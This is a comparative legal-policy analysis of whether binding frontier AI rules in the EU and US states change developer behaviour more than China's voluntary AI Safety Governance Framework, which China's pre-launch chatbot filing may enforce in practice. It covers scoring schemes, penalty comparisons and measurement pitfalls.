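# Does legal force predict practical force? Frontier AI rules in China, the EU and the United States

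## The question and the rules it concerns

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. China, the European Union and several American states now have rules for the companies that build them. Some of the rules concern catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale harm from weapons development, cyberattack or loss of human control over an AI system. These rules differ widely in legal force. The EU and the states have passed statutes with duties that an authority can enforce, while China's main text on severe AI risk is voluntary guidance.

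Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps, and set thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. This measure is rough because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Definitions of catastrophe also vary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frameworks, puts the threshold in the newer state laws at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. EU law also covers violations of fundamental rights and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

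*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the latest version of guidance from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It discusses whether self-improving AI could exceed human foresight and control, and it makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles. Developers have no legal duty to follow it. In California, by contrast, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers by law to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the companies under the act's main duties have annual revenues above $500 million.

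Someone who compared only the legal texts would expect SB 53 to change developers' behaviour more, but might expect the reverse after learning that Chinese authorities test public chatbots before registering them. The dispute is over whether formal bindingness predicts regulatory bite. *Formal bindingness* is the degree to which a text creates a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce. *Regulatory bite* is how much a rule or an official changes a developer's behaviour, compared with what the developer would have done anyway.

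### Chinese rules, from statute to guidance

Chinese AI rules differ in legal rank, which English translations tend to blur because "measures", "requirements" and "framework" can all sound equally official. Statutes rank highest. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and courts and agencies apply them. Some general statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, bear on AI. But as of 4 November 2026, China had no unified national statute on AI itself, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin on official plans to speed up work on one.

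The State Council, China's cabinet, put comprehensive AI legislation on its 2026 agenda, according to *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex. At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, described rules that would cover areas from data to computing resources. He also stressed that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. If the statute includes such a duty, the gap between China's formal rules and California's will narrow considerably.

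Departmental rules rank below statutes and the State Council's own regulations. Ministries and agencies issue them, and they bind companies. The lead agency on AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2021 through synthetic media in 2022 to a draft on generative AI in April 2023. The draft required both training data and model output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought chatbot developers might find impossible. He called the final text, the Interim Measures, significantly less restrictive. The CAC and six other bodies issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August.

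The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services that a company offers to the public in China, whatever the size of the model. They do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps in-house. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also go through the large-model filing, in which authorities test a service before accepting its registration. Public release, rather than model size, therefore triggers China's binding rules. Size has become a criterion only recently, in proposed export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes an October 2026 proposal to restrict exports of core technology for certain models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance.

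National standards rank lower and come in two kinds. Mandatory standards, prefixed GB, have legal force; one example is the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content. Recommended standards, prefixed GB/T, leave companies free to do otherwise unless a law, contract or regulator makes use of them. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a recommended standard, in effect since 1 November 2025. Its English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology find it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and frequent release of new models.

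Guidance sits at the bottom, and the Framework belongs there. TC260 issues a new version each September, during a national cybersecurity week:

- Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, the date in the English edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
- Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it, with the CAC guiding the work. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, as Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out.
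- Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under CAC guidance with research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's notice.

The framework's legal status has stayed the same across its three versions. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the first as neither mandatory law nor a national standard. The CAC's announcement used the phrase "technical document" for the second, in the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A foreign ministry spokesman presented the third as a set of recommendations, according to the Press Trust of India's paraphrase in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI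 Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Guidance can gain legal force, however. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and expect Chinese authorities to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Their best evidence is the labelling of AI-generated content. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 mapped out the standards it would need, and some labelling standards were in force by that autumn. But these standards concern the marking of synthetic media, so they are little evidence of how fast standards on weapons or loss of control would move. Risk grading has moved more slowly. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a grading standard. In July 2026 it published a draft on grading the security of AI applications, which China Briefing describes.

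### Duties in the EU and the American states

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers of rules for these models. The broader tier, Article 53, covers general-purpose models, and its duties begin at 10²³ operations, according to CSIS. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties.

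Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful tier:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

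The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Under the Act's timetable, both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These duties are broad, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply. A provider that declines to sign the Code must still meet Articles 53 and 55 some other way, so the Code is soft law backed by a statute.

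SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. (CSIS at one point gives January 2027, which is New York's starting date.) Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers that exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model.

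New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill, but legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection from the final text and adopted California's coverage test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the record up to December 2026 can mainly contain preparation for it. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS listed as recently approved in an analysis running to June 2026, keeps the outside evaluation that California and New York dropped. Anyone applying SB 315 to a particular company will need the threshold and starting date from the enrolled text.

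| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | The Code asks for it, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones and where no suitable evaluator exists | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Optional; developers disclose whether they used it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
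| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of covered models, and their outside evaluators | Mandatory | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The gap between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶ greatly affects how much each law covers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS uses, listed three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. On those figures, the EU's upper tier would cover about eighteen models, and California's main duties would apply to only two companies, xAI and OpenAI. The California count is probably too low, because outsiders can estimate training computation only for models whose developers reveal enough about them.

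The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI, and in June 2026 CSIS still described the states as acting without a federal framework. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override state laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Legal duties concerning frontier AI in the United States therefore come from state statutes, which Congress could override.

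### The rival claims

In China a public chatbot has to pass the filing before release, while neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The argument that Chinese guidance is strong starts from this difference. An official who can hold up a launch doesn't need a binding text on each point. The company will want approval for its next product too, so it has reason to treat a recommendation as a requirement. A Western authority, by contrast, has to find a breach of a written duty and defend its finding in court.

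Different analysts supply parts of this argument. A contributor to *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology run and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, holds that the CAC has not rushed to write new hard law because it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. If Sheehan and Singer are right about how fast guidance hardens, the Framework may become a standard. None of them ranks Chinese guidance above Western statutes. That conclusion comes from combining their observations with the licensing power.

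Official discretion is also used to argue that Chinese rules are weak. Sheehan reports that Westerners commonly dismiss the regulations as unimportant because the party can disregard them. He thinks this is a mistake, because the specific requirements still shape products. This dismissal and the case for strong guidance both rest on the premise that the written text does not confine Chinese officials, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

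The reply to the case for strong guidance is that Chinese officials have power but use it mainly to control political content. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan had earlier found information control to be a central aim of all three measures he studied. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* likewise lists the main concerns of regulation before May 2026 as generative AI, filing, content moderation and data compliance. On this account, a chatbot that says the wrong thing about the party will not launch, but officials largely leave it to the developer to consider whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank supports this account. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank ranked loss of control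 a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

Sheehan and Singer would qualify this point. They expect content to remain the top priority, but they see real new attention to weapons and loss of control in version 2.0. The October 2026 export proposal also came with an official appeal to keeping AI under human control. The reply is strongest as a claim about past enforcement.

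The two positions are partly compatible, because officials could have great leverage over companies and use nearly all of it on political matters. The two sides disagree about whether leverage over content extends to catastrophic risk, that is, whether a company that has learned to satisfy the CAC on speech also tests for dangerous capabilities because it thinks the CAC wants that.

Another possibility is that a rule's binding force may matter only when the authority has both the capacity and the will to enforce it. An authority with a strong statute achieves little if none of its staff can evaluate a frontier model, or if the politicians it answers to don't want to confront the company. Discretion has the same limits, since an official who cannot recognise a dangerous model has no reason to stop it. China's record on capacity is mixed. Sheehan credits its regulators with building expertise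 from one rule to the next, but he and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. If capacity and will determine how much a rule affects developers, its legal rank alone is a poor guide to its effect, and SB 53 could constrain developers heavily under one California attorney general and hardly at all under the next.

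## How to measure legal force and practical force separately

A measure of legal force should describe a rule and leave out its results. If a rule scored higher because companies obeyed it, researchers could not use the score to test whether binding rules change behaviour more than soft ones. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) follows this principle in its scheme for international agreements, which covers the features of rules and procedures but excludes compliance and how much the rules demand.

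### Three dimensions of legal force

*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Unconditional duties rank highest, followed by duties with escape clauses and then duties to "endeavour" to do something. Recommendations rank near the bottom, just above texts that expressly deny any legal effect.

*Precision* is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. A speed limit is precise, whereas a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards what counted as reckless.

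*Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and add to it. Abbott and colleagues score it separately for settling disputes and for making and implementing rules. Dispute settlement scores high when courts issue binding decisions and low when it relies on political bargaining.

Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise but expressly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues rank the combinations by giving obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. Precision comes last because a strong authority can supply it later. For example, the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without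 listing them, and courts have worked out the details case by case.

Formal bindingness therefore depends mostly on obligation and delegation. Precision affects how easily an authority can prove a breach. Companies will read a vague rule in their own favour if no authority can interpret it, but if a powerful regulator interprets it, the vagueness gives the regulator more discretion.

Abbott and colleagues designed the scheme for states, but it carries over fairly well to domestic law because they treat domestic statutes in developed legal systems as the model of hard law. They note that domestic law also varies, citing vague proclamations and limits on judicial review under authoritarian governments. For China, this means scoring the power of agencies separately from the power of courts to restrain them.

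### Scores for six instruments

The White House accord is the newest of the six texts to be scored. President Trump and executives from six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

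| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Framework | Low: a set of recommendations | Low to medium: principles and risks, with risk grading left to later standards | Low: TC260 can revise it, but no authority can enforce it |
| Interim Measures | High: they bind providers of public services | Medium: a clear filing duty, but broad duties on content | High for agencies, which test services before registering them; low for courts, which rarely restrain the agencies |
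| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | High: legal duties backed by fines | Medium: a numerical threshold, but broad duties to assess and mitigate risk | High: the Commission enforces, and EU courts can review its fines |
| Code of Practice | Low on its own: providers choose whether to sign | High: detailed procedures and reporting deadlines | Medium: the AI Office can use it in judging compliance with the Act |
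| SB 53 | High: legal duties backed by civil penalties | High on procedure, low on how safe a model must be | Medium: the attorney general can sue, but no agency can set safety standards |
| White House accord | Low: voluntary commitments | Low to medium: a defined structure of controls, but no testing method | Low: no agency supervises it |

These scores are judgements, and the delegation column was the hardest to fill. The AI Act scores high because only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a model that may pose systemic risk. California has no equivalent. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to test a model or order changes.

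Each score also needs a date, because legal instruments can become more binding or precise over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules. If officials turn parts of the Framework into mandatory standards, its obligation score should change when those standards take effect, not when an official announces the plan.

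Scoring texts one at a time can also mislead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a country's whole set of official instruments, because looking only at the best-known document can hide strengths and gaps elsewhere. Comparing only China's Framework with SB 53 would make Chinese law look softer than it is, since the Interim Measures bind many of the same companies. The comparison is closer to fair on catastrophic risk, because the Framework contains China's detailed advice on that subject. Prabhakar and colleagues also state that they assess what a country provides on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

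### A voluntary code that rests on a binding act

Although the Code of Practice scores low on obligation, a provider that signs it and then ignores it has a legal problem. A breach of the Code is not automatically an offence, because the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act. But the provider loses its simplest way of showing that it meets Articles 53 and 55, and gives the AI Office a reason to ask what it does instead.

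Abbott and colleagues note that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement. The Code is similar in that it is a non-binding text that gains force from a binding one, the Act. It therefore makes sense to score the Code once on its own and again as evidence under the Act.

The same check for any soft text, including the Framework, is whether a binding rule attaches a consequence to ignoring it. The AI Act does this for the Code. A mandatory standard or a written filing requirement could do it for the Framework. If Chinese officials merely act as though the Framework were compulsory, that counts as regulatory bite. Counting it as legal force as well would make the two measures agree by construction.

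### A statute that binds a company to its own plan

SB 53 poses the opposite problem because each large developer writes the framework it must follow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework to address, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The bill does not prescribe what the framework must say about these subjects, so a developer must explain how it defines a dangerous capability but can choose the definition.

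Once the framework is public, breaking it can lead to a penalty. The developer can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully withdraw a commitment it finds inconvenient, but it has to do so publicly.

This arrangement may discourage specific promises. A developer that pledges to run a named test before every launch gives the attorney general something definite to check, so it risks much more than one that pledges to "consider appropriate testing". The act bans materially false or misleading statements about risk, but this limits vague promises only a little, because they can be honest.

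SB 53 thus has high obligation, but the companies largely decide how strict it is. Abbott and colleagues leave strictness out of their scheme for this sort of reason, and a footnote in their article shows that a precise rule isn't necessarily strict either. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 will not slow them, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might, if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Likewise, a developer whose published plan only describes its current practice can follow the plan without changing what it does.

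### What counts as bite

Measuring a rule's practical force requires estimating what a developer would have done without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate has to come from comparison, for example with the company's earlier plans, with similar companies the rule doesn't cover, or with the same product in another country.

Five signs are worth looking for, and each has other possible causes:

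- *A delayed or cancelled launch.* This is good evidence when the company had announced a date and then names the rule or the authority as its reason. Technical faults and a shortage of chips also delay launches.
- *A changed model.* A developer might remove a capability or add refusals in one jurisdiction while leaving them out elsewhere. Differences in language or local demand can produce a similar pattern.
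- *New testing.* The developer begins to test for a danger that it had previously ignored. Investors, customers or a recent accident might have prompted the same step.
- *Information handed over.* SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Such a summary tells officials more than they knew, but the model may be no safer for it.
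- *A sanction.* A fine or suspension proves that an authority was willing to act. It also means that the threat of punishment had failed to secure compliance beforehand.

Each sign of practical force should be labeled with the kind of risk it concerns. When a Chinese company postpones a chatbot because of its answers on politics, the delay is strong evidence that the rules have practical force over content, but no evidence that they have any over biological weapons risks.

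### The maximum fines

The size of a possible fine is the easiest part of practical force to check. The European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the cap is €1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

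California can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. A company with $500 million, the level at which the main duties begin, takes about 17 and a half hours. The act does not define how to count violations, so several failures could add up to more than $1 million. But it would take 1,200 maximum penalties to equal the sum the EU could demand from the larger company, treating dollars and euros as equal.

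Legislators chose this low figure deliberately. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computation used in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts that bill's limits at 10% of the cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run with $200 million in computation costs, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

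China's maximum fine is the least certain of the three, because the Interim Measures set no fine of their own. Their Article 21 refers authorities to the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws contain no suitable penalty, authorities can warn the provider, order corrections and, in serious cases or after a refusal, suspend the service. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but only for violations involving personal data. The exact figure depends on the offence and the current statute, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The Framework is guidance, so it carries no fine.

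### Comparing a fine with a delay

Fines and launch delays can be put on one scale by estimating what each would cost a company that takes no precautions. For a risk domain *d*, such as political content or catastrophic risk, the expected cost is:

B_d = p_d × F + q_d × D × r

Here p_d is the chance of a fine over that kind of risk, and F is the size of the fine. q_d is the chance that officials delay a launch over it, D is the length of the delay in days, and r is the revenue lost per day. Strictly, p_d and q_d should be the amounts by which precautions would reduce those chances, since a careful company may still be fined or delayed.

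Consider a company that earns €365 million a year, or €1 million a day. Three per cent of its turnover is €10.95 million, so the EU's alternative cap of €15 million applies. If the chance of a maximum fine is 5%, the expected fine is:

0.05 × €15 million = €0.75 million

Now suppose the company instead faces an authority that may hold up its launch, with a 50% chance of a 60-day delay. The expected loss of revenue is:

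0.50 × 60 × €1 million = €30 million

The expected cost of the delay is forty times that of the fine. But these probabilities are invented, and they make the delay much more likely than the fine. If each had a 5% chance, the expected cost of the delay would be €3 million, only four times that of the fine. The example also assumes that the company earns nothing while it waits. If the new model would bring in a fifth of revenue and older products keep selling, the expected cost of a 50% chance of delay is €6 million rather than €30 million. Some customers may simply buy later, which lowers the loss further, though in a fast market others may go to a competitor and never return.

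For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of revenue. Revenue lost to a delay also grows with turnover, so the company's size doesn't affect the comparison between the two. If a fine and a delay are equally likely, any delay that stops all revenue for longer than about 11 days is the greater threat.

The result changes when authorities don't test for the danger in question. Suppose officials examine the company's chatbot closely for political content and never ask whether it could help someone make a weapon. For content, q_d stays at 50% and the expected cost is €30 million. For catastrophic risk, q_d is zero, so the whole delay term disappears:

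0 × 60 × €1 million = €0

If no fine applies either, this authority gives the company no financial reason to take precautions against catastrophic risk, however much the company fears a delay over content. The EU's modest €0.75 million is then the stronger incentive to take such precautions. Setting q_d to zero is an illustrative assumption that would need to be checked against evidence of Chinese practice.

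A small change would reverse the ranking again. A 1.25% chance of a 60-day delay has an expected cost of €0.75 million for this company, the same as the expected EU fine. The company acts on its own estimate of that chance, which officials can influence without any formal test. If managers believe the regulator is even 2% likely to stop a launch over weapons risk, the expected cost is €1.2 million. The argument over Chinese guidance may therefore depend on whether companies see that chance as negligible or just small.

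### From expected cost to changed behaviour

B_d measures the pressure on a company, and pressure produces bite only in some circumstances. Suppose a precaution costs c_d and is worth v_d to the company even with no rule, perhaps because it prevents accidents or reassures customers. Without the rule, the company takes the precaution if v_d is at least as large as c_d. With the rule, it does so if v_d + B_d is at least as large as c_d. The rule therefore changes the decision only when:

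v_d < c_d ≤ v_d + B_d

Suppose a testing programme costs €5 million. If it is worth €6 million to the company, the company will run it anyway, and no rule changes that decision. If it is worth €4.5 million, the EU's expected fine of €0.75 million is enough to make the company run it. If it is worth only €1 million, that fine is too small, but an expected delay costing €30 million would be more than enough. Whether an incentive changes the decision therefore depends both on its size and on how much the programme is already worth to the company.

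The model is crude because it leaves out reputation, staff loyalty and relations with officials, all of which can make an infringement more damaging to a company than the fine alone. Abbott and colleagues make a similar point about international law, where states comply with a rule for many reasons besides its legal status, so the effect of that status is hard to isolate.

### How measurements go wrong

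The number of fines is a poor measure of practical force, even though fines are public and easy to compare. An authority may impose none because every company complied, or because it never investigated anyone. These cases support opposite conclusions about practical force, and telling them apart requires evidence of what the authority did, such as the inquiries it opened or the documents it demanded. Timing can also distort the count. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, so a count ending in December 2026 covers only five months. During that period, some companies may hand over documents because refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, and a count of fines would miss this compliance.

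It is just as easy to credit a rule with things that companies were already doing. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature stated that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. According to CSIS, twenty leading companies had also signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement of May 2024 that includes such frameworks. If one of those companies published a framework in 2026, the publication alone is poor evidence that SB 53 changed anything.

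Politics makes this error common. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The duties that pass are therefore often the ones that large companies find easiest to accept. Practical force is more likely to show among developers that had published little before the law, or under a duty that goes beyond common practice, such as the outside evaluation required in Illinois.

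A before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect. A company might have dropped its framework in 2026 if California hadn't made one compulsory. Its behaviour would then look unchanged, even though the law was the reason it kept the framework. The proper baseline is what the company would have done in 2026 without the law, and its conduct in 2024 is only a rough guide to that. Internal plans, or the choices of similar companies that the law does not cover, may be better evidence.

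Companies may also comply before a rule takes effect. SB 53 became law three months before it took effect, and AI Act duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. A company that expects a duty may begin testing early or abandon a risky feature during development. If a researcher compares conduct just before and just after the starting date, these changes fall into the "before" period and the rule appears to have no effect. The comparison should begin when companies could first reasonably expect the duty. That date is uncertain because bills change. California's bill, for example, originally set a $10 million maximum penalty that never became law.

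Finally, outsiders often see only the applications that succeeded. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 100 registered AI services. The list would look the same whether there had been 100 applications or 1,000. It also omits companies that withdrew and doesn't show how many successful applicants changed their models before approval. An analyst who treats the list as the full record will underestimate the procedure's effect. But the missing cases don't prove strict control, since applicants may have failed because of incomplete paperwork.

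American records have a similar gap. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, a developer could report a serious incident to the state and change its safeguards as a result without leaving any public record.

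## Checking whether China's filing system enforces the soft guidance

The large-model filing could make companies follow the Framework if officials can keep a service offline until they approve it, and if their tests draw on the Framework. Officials seem able to hold back public chatbots. There is much less evidence that the Framework shapes what they test, least of all on catastrophic risk.

### The procedure step by step

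China opened its algorithm registry in 2022, under rules for recommendation algorithms such as those that choose items in a news feed. A provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service. Sheehan found in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* that the CAC collects far more through these filings than it publishes. In the registry's user manual, the CAC asks which datasets the provider trained the algorithm on and whether the input data include biometric or identity information. Even so, a company that files after launch is notifying the regulator rather than asking permission.

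The Interim Measures extended this system to generative AI. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. It also covers changing and cancelling a filing. It does not mention test accounts, retraining or waiting for approval.

In practice, authorities added all of these by building a harder procedure alongside the old one. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 study published in the China newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise. The study draws on Chinese policy documents, legal commentary, and interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing. The table follows the sequence the lawyers described and compares it with Article 17.

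| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm registration | The company files details of its algorithm with a self-assessment. Many products need nothing more. | Article 17 |
| Call to large-model filing | Authorities ask for a further filing if the product faces the public. | Practice |
| Documents | The company submits papers including a security self-assessment, its service agreement, rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. | Article 17 requires a security assessment; the full package comes from practice and technical standards |
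| Test accounts | The company lets the provincial cyberspace office try the model before launch. | Practice |
| Retraining | The company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. | Practice |
| Acceptance | The CAC accepts the filing and the service can go online. | Article 17 requires a filing; delaying the launch until acceptance is practice |
| Later contact | Officials and the company keep talking after launch, much as they do with content platforms. | Article 17 requires updates to the filing; the continuing exchange is practice |

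One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that formal lawmaking might follow. The Cyberspace Administration of China does claim a legal basis, however. Its latest notice of accepted services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes the filing as work that it carries out under the Interim Measures. A provider therefore has a clear legal duty to file, but the Measures do not specify what its model must do to pass, which gives officials much more discretion than the text suggests.

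### Registration or licence

Sheehan and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Chinese registries normally just record things such as construction projects, published books and the colour of cars, and Sheehan stresses that they are not meant to be licensing systems. In 2023, however, regulators began to treat the registration of generative AI more like licensing. According to Sheehan, they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. At first they judged this through informal exchanges with each company. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published a draft with specific tests for a model to pass before registration.

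Zhang reports in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the requirement had loosened since late 2023. Lawyers had observed that many AI firms now only registered their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Her footnote cites interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. It omits the number of interviewees and the kinds of product they had in mind.

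The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the same article, Zhang calls China the first and only country to require a licence for launching such services, and she notes that 11 firms received one on 31 August 2023. She argues that officials then relaxed the licensing system, while Sheehan describes how they had tightened it earlier in 2023.

Bit Wise set out to test the two views against each other. Its interviews took place four to six months after Zhang's, and the lawyers still described test accounts and repeated fine-tuning, which counts against a general relaxation. Bit Wise concluded that regulators clearly get access to public products before launch and can block them. But Sheehan commented on a draft of the study, so it is not a wholly independent check on his view. Lawyers whom companies hire for difficult filings may also see few of the easy ones.

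Zhang's lawyers may have been describing a different kind of product. The CAC now requires a generative AI service to complete its filing with the national office, while an application that directly calls an already filed model, for instance through an API, only has to register with the local office. If the Hong Kong lawyers were advising companies that built applications on other firms' models, both accounts are correct, because Sheehan was describing the model developers. Zhang's article does not settle whether they were. The lawyers may instead have mistaken the first step for the whole procedure, since the CAC directs applicants for both filing and registration to their local office.

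The national filing is the one relevant to frontier AI. *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a legal practice article on Mondaq, explains that a company usually needs the full national filing if it trains its own model and offers it to the Chinese public, or if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it under its own name. Sheehan's description is therefore the better guide for a frontier developer with a public chatbot, at least until mid-2024.

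Bit Wise could not establish who runs the tests. Some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced them to other agencies, but the study could not identify any. Some sources thought provincial offices tested models themselves, while others thought they forwarded the papers to Beijing, and practice may differ by province. The sources also disagreed on whether a company can start the large-model filing or must wait for the CAC to request it. No official document describes what the testers ask, though every insider expected content to come first. The lawyers also said the procedure varied by company and could change within three months, so several of these details may be out of date.

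### The number of accepted filings

By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 large-model filings, according to Bit Wise. Later totals come from the CAC's notices and from reports of them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025, the Mondaq article gives the total for April 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the total for August.

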